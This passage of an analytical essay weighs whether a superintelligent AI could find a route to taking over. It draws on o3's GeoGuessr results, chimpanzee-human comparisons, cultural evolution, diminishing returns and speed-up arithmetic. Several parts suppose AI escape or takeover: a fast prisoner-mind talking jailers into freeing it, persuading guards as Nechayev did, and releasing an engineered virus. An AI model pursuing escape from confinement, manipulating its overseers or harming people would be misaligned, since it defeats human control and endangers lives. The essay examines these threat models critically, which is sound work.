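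Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, 50 with a route and 50 without. People fail in 40 of the worlds with a route and in all 50 of those without. Of the 90 worlds where people fail, 40 have a route, so learning that people failed should lower your confidence that a route exists from 50 percent to 40/90, or about 44 percent.

So failing to think of a route is evidence against there being one, but only weak evidence. If routes are harder to think of than this, the 80 percent rises towards 100, and at 100 percent the failure would leave the starting figure unchanged, but it could never raise it.

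The table gives the result for other starting figures and other rates of failure, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Starting confidence that a route exists | If people would miss it 20% of the time | If they would miss it 80% of the time | If they would miss it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

The starting figure matters far more than the failed search, unless the search was good enough to find most routes that exist. It might be that good in a small, well-understood domain such as ordinary chemistry. But Nielsen's point about describable recipes implies that the search would miss close to 100 percent of the routes that only a superhuman mind could find.

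The 44 percent is also only the chance that a route exists. Estimating premise 3 requires multiplying it by the chance that a particular machine would find the route and be able to follow it. The initial 50 percent was arbitrary. Anyone who uses such a figure has to justify it with evidence about what intelligence has achieved before, what physics allows or what AI systems can already do.

### Alexander's photographs

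In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander thought he might have found evidence of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* begins with an argument about a chimpanzee. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Similarly, a superintelligence might have strategies as far beyond our imagination as helicopters are beyond the chimp's.

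Alexander also offers a good argument for the sceptics. Humans can imagine far more than they can do, and we tell stories about starships without being able to build one. If a superintelligence built a starship, we would be impressed, but we would have expected something of the sort. Perhaps there are no surprises like the helicopter left, only "a lot of starships that might or might not get built".

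He said he first felt like the chimp when he watched o3, then OpenAI's newest model, play GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a Google Street View picture was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3 identified the exact California beach in a photograph showing little except sand, surf and sky. Readers suspected that it had used hidden location data or cheated in some other way.

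So Alexander tested it himself, using a long set of instructions Piper had developed. He took one picture from Street View and the rest from old personal photographs that had never been online. He copied screenshots into a drawing program to remove any hidden data, and flipped the images left to right to make them harder to match with Street View.

| Picture | Where Alexander took or found it | o3's first guess |
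|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | The Texas–New Mexico border | The right region; when pressed, a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A college dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | A large public university, perhaps Ohio State |
| Blades of grass in close-up | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
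| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| The whole house behind the grass | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The first two results astonished Alexander. The others were ordinary or poor, though o3 correctly dated the dorm room to the early 2000s. Once he told it that the river photograph was from 2008, its first guess was the Mekong, but it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

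He concluded that the feat was real and that the experience "slightly calms my nerves". The model seemed to use clues that humans understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture contained too few of them. But he wasn't sure he could trust this calm, because anything might look reasonable once it has happened.

Alexander's readers tested o3 themselves, with mixed results collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The model placed Siberian streets thousands of kilometres from their real locations and mistook central Illinois for Japan. A reader who tried ten photographs noticed that it did best on tourist destinations, which people photograph constantly. Alexander thought this was the most useful rule anyone had proposed, and it fits both Piper's beach and his own Nepalese trail. Another reader, Daniel Kang,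 argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr because the answers are easy to check. Alexander found that plausible, but noted that older models with less of this training did almost as well on one benchmark.

### What has anyone measured since?

Alexander's test had no human opponent. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a player ranked just below the game's top division. o3 narrowly won on points over five rounds, though Patterson's guess was closer in three of them. Alexander objected that Patterson's pictures were too easy and that Patterson hadn't used Piper's instructions.

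The second objection has not held up. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), Goedecke ran o3 on 200 photographs with and without the instructions. Its median error was 102 km with them and 83 km without.

Researchers have also compared newer models with much better players. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three experts, including the 2025 world champion, named the correct country 90 to 97 percent of the time, and the best model did so 91 percent of the time. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 42 rounds from world championship finals, where a perfect guess earns 5,000 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average of the models at 4,352, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two finalists in each round. Its average rose to 4,646 when the researchers stopped it from moving around, which had been using up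 its limited number of steps.

Mao and colleagues warn that this is not a matched comparison. The human players had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, and counting the better of two guesses makes them look more accurate. Still, neither study shows a model clearly beating the best humans. Models do better against ordinary players. The six beginner to intermediate volunteers in *GeoAgent* (2026) had average errors ranging from 1,720 to 3,751 km.

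So the performance that made Alexander feel like a chimp seeing a helicopter for the first time was roughly that of a human expert. He couldn't tell this from his own astonishment, because most people don't know how good the best players are.

The later work also weakens one of his reasons for calm. He knew which clues o3 used mainly from its own explanations, but Talreja and colleagues found that models are much worse at explaining their guesses than at making them. They often settle on a place straight away and then justify it, sometimes with details that aren't in the picture. The failures on the grass and the brown water are better evidence that o3 needed visible clues, because they don't depend on its explanations.

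Models' skill at geolocation hasn't grown steadily either. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in August 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat retested 24 models on its own holiday photographs. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than its earlier o4-mini-high, while a Google product came first. Goedecke later found median errors of around 160 km for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, nearly twice o3's.

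### Is our threshold for "magic" too low?

Some of Alexander's readers told him to watch Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player famous for guesses that look impossible. In his follow-up, Alexander drew a more worrying lesson from Rainbolt, who, if he is as good as he seems, is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp. Alexander argued that anyone who wouldn't have believed this of a human should expect a superintelligence to surprise them even more.

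*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a LessWrong post from around the same time, makes a general argument out of this. It lists several people who have already done things most of us would call magic:

- Rainbolt identified Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky.
- The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his empire from prison.
- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight.
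- The chess champion Magnus Carlsen played ten people at once while blindfolded.
- The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

The post treats Guzmán and Voss as the most relevant examples for anyone who hopes to keep an AI locked up.

Commenters disputed the examples on the list. Rainbolt's most famous clips are carefully selected, and he credits deliberate practice. Strong chess players already have to picture positions many moves ahead, so playing blindfolded adds less difficulty than it seems to. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother ran the cartel and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Robbers surrounded by police usually do best to surrender, so Voss may have been persuading them to do what was already in their interest. One commenter added that a few of these abilities wouldn't make him an emperor,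 and that he could match Wiltshire with a camera and Carlsen with a chess program.

These replies are mostly right about the individual cases. The post's author conceded that an AI in a sealed environment would lack Guzmán's money, but didn't think this would make much difference. Another commenter offered a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over enough of his prison guards with propaganda to make contact with a terrorist cell outside. His case suggests that talk alone can sometimes get around confinement. We can't tell from his case how often this happens, because nobody keeps a record of prisoners whose guards ignored them.

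A weaker form of the general argument holds. People do underestimate what is possible, even for other people, so their failure to imagine a route to takeover counts for less as evidence that none exists. In the Bayesian example, this raises the 80 percent failure rate and moves the answer back towards 50 percent, but never above it.

Defenders in the comments therefore shifted to arguing that a mind with every extraordinary skill at once would be dangerous, even if one such skill may not be. A sceptic replied that this "seems to assume most of the conclusion", since no human has ever combined many such skills. The post's author answered that language models already have expert or above-average knowledge in a great many fields. That is true, and no human specialist has such broad knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that every skill improves together. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's models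 were remarkably good at working out where photographs were taken, but a year later they had lost part of that ability.

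## Can better thinking produce a difference in kind?

Defenders of premise 3 often compare humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, and a human brain is only about four times the size of theirs. But humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive in the wild only if we leave them enough forest. If a modest biological difference can separate two species so widely, the defenders argue, a machine that thinks better than we do could leave us just as far behind.

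Whether that follows depends on what caused the gap, and on whether any gains of the same size are left.

### From chimpanzees to the Moon

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment features an AI built to make paperclips, which ends up turning everything into paperclips, including people. The commentator Richard Hanania criticizes the view of intelligence behind it in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* He describes that view as a single scale, on which he gives a fly an IQ of 4, an ape 40, an ordinary person 100 and a genius 160. On this view, the fly can't do much, the ape can dominate a few square miles of forest, and people can build cities. A superintelligence might score a thousand or a million, and its power would grow to match.

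Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from how human brains evolved, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough to turn our ape-like ancestors into humans, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information, and that our ancestors made this progress without needing, say, a hundred times more brain tissue. The mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, didn't need a brain even twice the normal size.

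Yudkowsky's second argument is about energy. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking no longer helped our ancestors survive and have children, natural selection would have favoured the lower energy use, and brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He admits that this doesn't show how much it was worth. He also allows that the benefits may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

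Brains stopped growing partly for physical reasons, as Aaronson argued with his example of the birth canal. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) adds further constraints: nerve signals are slow, some of the brain's components are unreliable, and a larger brain has to devote a growing share of its volume to wiring. None of these limits means that more intelligence would stop being useful. It would be a coincidence if the gains from better thinking ran out at exactly the point where biology made further growth impractical.

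### Was it the brain or the culture?

Humans and chimpanzees differ in more than their brains, which is a problem for the comparison. There are far more of us, and we can talk and write. Yudkowsky points out that the more we credit the Moon landing to these advantages, the less we can credit it to better brains.

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information over many generations within a community, or "collective brain", not from innate brainpower. Calculus, the telephone and natural selection each occurred independently to more than one person, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating and that no single genius was essential. The paper also cites research on American patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that people with the same surname produced more patents if they lived in counties where people's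 backgrounds were more diverse.

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that lost European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. One expedition took camels into the Australian interior. The camels escaped and did well, because they can smell water a mile away and digest food that would poison a human. People have to learn from other people how to find water and safe food.

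Some of what people learn from others is very hard to work out alone. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to slowly poison anyone who eats it regularly. South American peoples developed a long procedure that makes it safe. When the plant reached Africa without the procedure, people ate it and became ill.

These cases show how much depends on inherited knowledge, but not that brainpower matters little, because the explorers and the foragers had the same kind of brain. An explorer who joined a band of foragers could have learned their methods, as their children did, but a chimpanzee couldn't have. Yudkowsky imagines a device that copies skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, and an objector who says that chimpanzees with this device would still probably never understand linear algebra, "even in a million years".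 On this view, culture and intelligence are both necessary, and we can't neatly separate their contributions.

*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes much further and calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none". But it also says that evolution adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly, and a talent for learning is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence.

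The Neanderthals come closer to a real test. They had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and Henrich suggests that those people may have been less able as individuals but better connected or better armed, though he says nobody knows what gave them their advantage. Brain size is also a poor guide to intelligence, as Henrich puts its correlation with IQ at only about 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match.

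Henrich's theory also offers another explanation for the brain growth that Yudkowsky relies on. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, our ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years mainly because the extra neurons helped them learn from others and pass knowledge on. If so, bigger brains were a net benefit, but that benefit depended on there being something to learn.

### Could the jump happen again?

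If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a gap like that may open only once. A species that starts to accumulate knowledge gains a huge advantage over one that can't, but it can start only once. Better brains would then bring improvements, but not another leap of that kind.

Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously. His first reply is that humans could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". He argues that people pass on their knowledge slowly and lose much of it along the way, while AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another.

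A sceptic can answer that the step from passing on no knowledge to passing on 1 percent might matter most. A crude way to score a civilisation is to multiply its number of minds by the share of their knowledge they pass on. A thousand minds that pass on 1 percent score 10, which is more than a hundred million that pass on nothing and score zero. But a thousand minds that pass on everything score only 1,000, while a hundred million that pass on 1 percent score a million, so better sharing wouldn't make up for such a difference in numbers.

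Yudkowsky's best reply is that the gains that followed the printing press seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing, even though it arrived long after both. That would be odd if nearly all the benefit of sharing knowledge had come at the start. This evidence isn't conclusive, because printing also reached a larger population with more knowledge to share, but it suggests that such gains can happen more than once. Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

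### What does an AI gain from the written record?

Crawford's readers replied that an AI with internet access begins with all of human knowledge. Henrich's theory strengthens that reply, because if humans surpassed chimpanzees through shared knowledge, a machine that absorbs it gets our main advantage without spending twenty years growing up.

Patel put a version of this to Henrich, suggesting that AI systems could copy everything they know, communicate without words and hold the whole internet in mind at once, and that we would seem to them like the people once isolated in Tasmania. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions. He worried that a population of identical minds would lack what drives cultural evolution, such as lucky mistakes in copying, chance meetings and shocks from outside. He mentioned a Silicon Valley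 study that found companies cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Patel proposed running many different versions of the AIs, and Henrich accepted that this could help.

The written record is also incomplete, because it leaves out much of what foragers know through practised skill. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, make good bows, but when researchers asked what would happen with a different kind of wood, the bowmakers couldn't say. Men in foraging societies are strongest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40, because there is so much to learn about animals and their tracks.

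A more important limit is that humans have the same record, so reading it only lets the machine catch up. To get ahead, the machine would have to combine knowledge from more fields than any person can master, or discover something new.

*Limits to Learning* argues that new discoveries require trial and error, however clever the learner. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, surpassed centuries of human experience within days. But it could learn by playing against itself as many times as needed, because a simulated game of Go is the same as a real one. Nobody has a simulation that reproduces the world this exactly. The post concludes that an AI attempting something as unprecedented as a takeover would almost certainly have to fail conspicuously first.

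A machine can get useful feedback without acting in public. Sotala notes that chess players spend more time studying masters' published games than playing opponents. They guess the master's next move, compare it with the move played and work out what they missed. An AI could likewise test its understanding of people on the vast number of conversations already online. Sotala thinks it could also learn a great deal about software security and mathematics this way, but that physics would probably need new experiments. Before relying on a takeover plan, an AI would still have to learn how well its predictions hold up when people are trying to stop it, and old conversations contain little evidence about that.

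### Can humans already understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, because there is no higher kind of understanding for it to reach. Greg Egan imagines a "General Intelligence Theorem" to the same effect in his 2002 novel *Schild's Ladder*, so the novel's future has many fast human-level minds but no superintelligences.

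The idea resembles a principle about computers. Even a very simple computer, given enough time and memory, can do any calculation that a more powerful one can. Yudkowsky replies that we can't infer from what someone can do in principle how long it would take or what resources it would need. Some people will probably never understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal, never got bored and had an endless supply of paper, they could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky says an immortal mouse would also pass this test of universality, and nobody thinks mice are our equals.

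A supporter of Deutsch could object that following instructions isn't explaining, so the mouse doesn't qualify. That may rescue the claim that humans are universal, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reject premise 3. If a machine could understand a new weapon in an afternoon and people would need a century, both could understand it in principle, but only the machine would have it when it mattered. (How far speed alone could go is a separate question.)

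Extra memory is also a significant advantage. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Sotala draws on, found that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually consider only about three causes and six steps. A mind that could keep track of 300 causes might understand things that no person could grasp as a whole, even if a person could check each part.

Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems to be one humans could grasp. He doesn't consider this strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless. The pattern arises partly because we are unlikely to imagine in any detail a technology we couldn't grasp.

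### Where do the returns diminish?

Hanania thinks the biggest problem with predictions of catastrophe is that they ignore diminishing returns to intelligence, though he calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence is low. He argues that extra intelligence is useless when a problem is too easy. Once you understand that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer won't help you understand it better. Extra intelligence can also be nearly useless when a problem is too hard. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80 about how America could bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would improve the answer much further. He also thinks no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we know, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for Kansas City.

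He suspects that most problems fall into one of these two groups. We notice the few in between, such as writing a great novel or making a discovery in physics, because people differ in how well they do them.

Hanania's readers replied that he had chosen the wrong kind of problem, because he had imagined the AI working its way up through ordinary politics, from California to Washington to the rest of the world. They argued that an AI that only wanted humans out of the way wouldn't have to govern them and could release an engineered virus instead. In his follow-up, Hanania called these the most important comments he had received. He also withdrew his argument that society is too complex for any machine to model well enough to control. One reader had pointed out that people drive from Los Angeles to New York without predicting what every other driver will do.

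But even if killing is easier than ruling, it may still be hard. Returns to intelligence could also diminish in biology, so we still need to ask how much a cleverer designer could achieve there and what laboratory work would be needed. Another reader agreed with Hanania that returns diminish, but thought that how they diminish depends on the domain. Even a mind with an IQ of 1,000 might make no progress on the three-body problem, which involves predicting how three objects move under each other's gravity, but it might do extremely well running a hedge fund.

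### The physicists are not running the world

If intelligence brought power, we might expect the cleverest people to be in charge. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel concluded that he had defined power instead. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, he suspects it might correlate less with extreme power than height does.

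Patel argues that presidents are powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept their authority, not because they can out-think everyone. The link between intelligence and power may be stronger for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary ways, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

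The usual reply is that humans span a narrow range of intelligence. Among basketball players between 6 ft 5 and 6 ft 7, height would barely predict who scores most, but height still matters in basketball. Similarly, one of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If we included chimpanzees in the comparison, the link between intelligence and power would look overwhelming.

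But chimpanzees also lack our culture, which brings back the earlier problem. And because humans span a narrow range of intelligence, the weak link between intelligence and power among them doesn't establish whether a far more intelligent machine would gain little power or much.

Some evidence comes from the top of the human range. Sotala cites a 50-year American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people. About 1 percent of the general population holds a patent. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter and 7.5 percent of the highest quarter held one, as did 19 percent of those who ranked about one in 10,000. Similarly, 1 percent of the general population earns a doctorate, compared with 20 percent of the lowest quarter of the top group and 32 percent of the highest.

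So extra ability keeps helping, at least with invention, well beyond the point where Hanania expects it to matter little. Upbringing probably contributes too. Henrich says people are nine times more likely to patent in a field if their parent of the same sex did. We couldn't work out who ends up with power from even the clearest result about patents.

### Sotala's estimate of headroom

Sotala asked how much better than human experts a machine could become. He began with research on how people acquire expertise, and divided expertise into two abilities. The first is recognising patterns, which lets an experienced firefighter tell at once what kind of fire is burning. The second is mental simulation, which experts use in unfamiliar situations to imagine what each possible action would lead to.

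Sotala's main evidence on mental simulation comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which asked questions such as whether Greece would stay in the EU. Tetlock scored the answers on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After a year the best participants, or superforecasters, averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala infers that they weren't considering vastly more factors than everyone else. If considering a few more factors helps so much, a machine that could handle hundreds might do far better.

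This is suggestive, but the superforecasters were human, so their success shows that most people have room to improve, not that anything can improve on the best people. Sotala also recognises that giving a machine more memory chips wouldn't automatically give it the relevant kind of memory. Human working memory may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant, which is a matter of software.

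Sotala could point to machines that already recognized patterns people couldn't. By 2016, programs could use a person's Facebook "likes" to judge their personality slightly more accurately than their friends could. AlphaGo had played moves that professional Go players found creative. He expected better systems to find useful patterns in areas where people see none.

Sotala doesn't estimate how far AI could surpass human ability. He concludes that no machine could plan for every contingency, because prediction has limits, but that it wouldn't have to. A chess master wins by responding better than the opponent to whatever happens, without working out the whole game in advance. Sotala found nothing to suggest that AI must stop near the human level, and no minimum time it would need to get far beyond it. He therefore considers a takeover within days or weeks to be "within the range of plausibility".

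Failing to find a minimum time, as in that last claim, is different from having evidence that the time would be short. Sotala also leaves out the other advanced AI systems that would probably exist by then, some of which people could use to detect and resist the first.

His case that there is some room to improve on human thinking is much stronger. Human brains evolved under constraints that machines don't share, and greater ability still brings gains at the top of the human range, so we are unlikely to be at the limit in most kinds of thinking. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how much of our advantage comes from better brains and how much from accumulated culture.

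None of this shows how much a particular skill could improve, and the quality of today's experts is an unreliable guide. In a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Experts might perform badly because their field is unpredictable, in which case a superintelligence would do little better. Or they might rarely find out whether they were right, in which case a machine with better feedback could improve enormously. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until modern meteorology made it one of the fields where experts do well.

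## How far would speed and numbers go without better thinking?

Even if no machine ever thinks better than the best humans, a defender of premise 3 can still appeal to speed and numbers. A machine could think much faster than those humans, and its owners could run a great many copies of it.

### A thousand years of Einstein

In his debate with Pinker, Aaronson proposed a sped-up Einstein, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any situation but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, Aaronson expects it would discover special relativity within a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took about one year for the first and eleven years for the second, and a thousandth of those times is roughly nine hours and four days. In a year, the AI would do a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

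Aaronson then adds equally fast versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to talk to thousands of sped-up copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. He thinks these minds would soon dominate intellectual life, leaving the original humans little to do except understand and carry out the fast minds' ideas.

Aaronson's example avoids Pinker's complaint that nobody can say what "smarter than humans" means, because it starts with a mind that really existed and changes only how long it has to think. He takes for granted that a computer can simulate a brain neuron by neuron, and if it can, it can also run the simulation faster. He explained that he chose this roundabout example, instead of simply imagining someone better than Einstein, to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. He doesn't expect anyone to build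 AI this way.

Vinge doubted in 1993 that speed alone would achieve much. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". He compared this to speeding up a dog's mind, and asked whether even a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would produce anything a person would call insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

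But even weak superhumanity worried Vinge. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that one week for them is about 19,000 years for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" to give them that would incidentally set him free.

The dog lacks something that extra time can't supply. With more time, humans as a species went from stone tools to computers. A sped-up human would be stuck like the dog only on a problem that people could never solve, however long they worked. Deutsch denies that such problems exist, and if he is right, a superintelligence would need only speed and memory.

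### Ten more yes-or-no choices

Pinker gave two reasons why a thousandfold speed-up would achieve less than Aaronson thinks. One is that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity.

If describing a theory means answering a series of yes-or-no questions, ten questions allow 1,024 different theories, and each further question doubles the number. A researcher with time to check every theory that takes up to 20 questions to describe could check all those that take up to 30 by working a thousand times faster, or up to about 33 by working ten thousand times faster. If the true theory takes 100 questions to describe, neither speed-up makes a noticeable difference. Pinker concludes that progress depends on searching the tiny fraction of possible theories where the true ones are likely to be, and that this takes better rather than faster thinking.

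Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein didn't check theories one by one. He had an extraordinary sense of where to look, and the simulation would have the same sense, because it is a simulation of Einstein. The thought experiment speeds up someone who already knows how to avoid the exponential search. (Some problems may offer no shortcuts to anyone, but that would limit every kind of intelligence.)

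I think of Pinker's arithmetic as correct for blind search, and Aaronson's reply as correct for Einstein.

 Their disagreement is really about how long a good sense of direction lasts.

In a comment, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre researcher of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Davis accepted that a faster Einstein might have produced his great 1905 papers within a day, but doubted that anyone could say how much more would have followed.

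Einstein's career is some evidence that extra thinking time has limits. *Einstein-Years*, a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, points out that he spent his last decades on a unified theory and made no useful progress. The post doesn't blame his age, but argues that his background, temperament and interests suited certain problems, which eventually ran out. It suggests that if one genius had a thousand years, "the well would eventually run dry".

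Aaronson would call that a radical position, though Einstein's later career makes it look fairly reasonable. But it isn't enough to make the sceptic's case. According to the same post, Einstein wouldn't have produced the Standard Model, today's theory of fundamental particles, even with a century to work, whereas many physicists working over a century did. If the machine simulates a whole population of scientists and keeps generating new ones, Aaronson's argument works again, but the machine would need far more computing power.

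### Waiting for the experiment

Pinker's other reason, like Kelly's point about the collider, is that science needs evidence, which arrives "at a rate set by the world". Researchers also use the results to decide which theories to consider next, so they can't do all the thinking first and all the experiments afterwards. Aaronson had anticipated some of this. His Einstein can ask human physicists to do experiments, but the wait for answers feels extremely long to him. At a thousand times normal speed, a one-day experiment feels like almost three years.

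Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A project might take 100 weeks, with 90 spent on thinking and 10 on experiments. If the thinking went a thousand times faster, those 90 weeks would shrink to about 15 hours. The experiments would still take 10 weeks, so the project would be only about 10 times faster. If thinking took 99 of the 100 weeks, the project would be about 91 times faster.

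| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

Speeding up thinking 10,000 times instead of 1,000 times barely matters except in the bottom row, because almost all the remaining time is already waiting. Christiano estimated that a small team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. No speed of thought could produce that gain on a single project unless waiting made up less than one ten-thousandth of the work.

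The formula assumes that the fast thinker follows the same steps as everyone else, which is too pessimistic. It could spend more thought on choosing each experiment, run several at once, or get more out of data that people already have. Mateus Araújo, another commenter on Aaronson's post, observed that the theories Einstein built special relativity on were in place by 1862. A fast enough physicist could have found it 43 years early without waiting for a single new result. Nobody knows how many discoveries are lying around in this way today. (How much experiment a new technology would need is a question for engineering.)

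A takeover is a contest, so the AI's speed relative to its human rivals also matters. The rivals have to wait for experiments too, and they think more slowly. Finishing in one year what takes everyone else ten would be a serious advantage, even though a tenfold speedup is far less than a thousandfold one.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts that even an AI that improves itself couldn't hurry some things. It couldn't find out what a drug does over decades of use, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. These bottlenecks matter in ordinary life, but an AI trying to seize power might not care about long-term side effects or wait for an election. The friendship example is more relevant, because gaining someone's trust could be part of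 the AI's plan.

### Where does the figure of 10,000 come from?

Aaronson chose his thousandfold speed-up for illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares try to calculate a figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of their book's online supplement. A transistor can switch on and off at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so the transistor is 10 million times faster. But one switch does much less than one firing of a neuron, so they suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the same work. That reduces the speed advantage to 10,000 times.

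At that speed, a machine would do 27 years of thinking in a day, and a one-hour experiment would seem to last more than a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that the thousand operations cover the signal a neuron sends, but not the work of deciding whether to send it. They say researchers disagree about how many transistors that decision would take, but they themselves would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in a row. They also admit that the simplest such device, with its rules built into the circuits, couldn't learn, and they aren't predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would require.

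The calculation also leaves out the time a computer takes to move data between its memory and its processor, which often limits the speed of language models. It doesn't cover how much such a machine would cost or who could write the software. So it supports the claim that physics allows human-style thinking at enormous speed, but it gives no reason to expect that speed from any particular AI.

### How fast do today's models work?

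A large software project in 2026 gives a rough answer. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that Bun had repeatedly suffered. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that the work took 11 days and involved about 64 AI agents at its peak.

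The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long in ordinary English. If all 64 ran the whole time, each wrote about 11 tokens a second, or roughly 500 words a minute, compared with about 150 for a person speaking. The agents also took in 5.9 billion tokens of new material, or about 4,400 words a minute each, which is nearly 20 times as fast as most people read.

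These figures are crude. There were probably fewer than 64 agents at times, in which case each one was faster. The agents also spent some of their time waiting for other programs, and speaking isn't the same as thinking. But Claude was nowhere near writing 10,000 times as fast as a person speaks, which would mean finishing a 100,000-word novel in four seconds.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the agents finished about 33 times faster. Most of that gain came from the number of agents. Three engineers work perhaps 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 agents running day and night for 11 days work about 17,000. By this reckoning, each agent did only about a third as much work per hour as an engineer would have.

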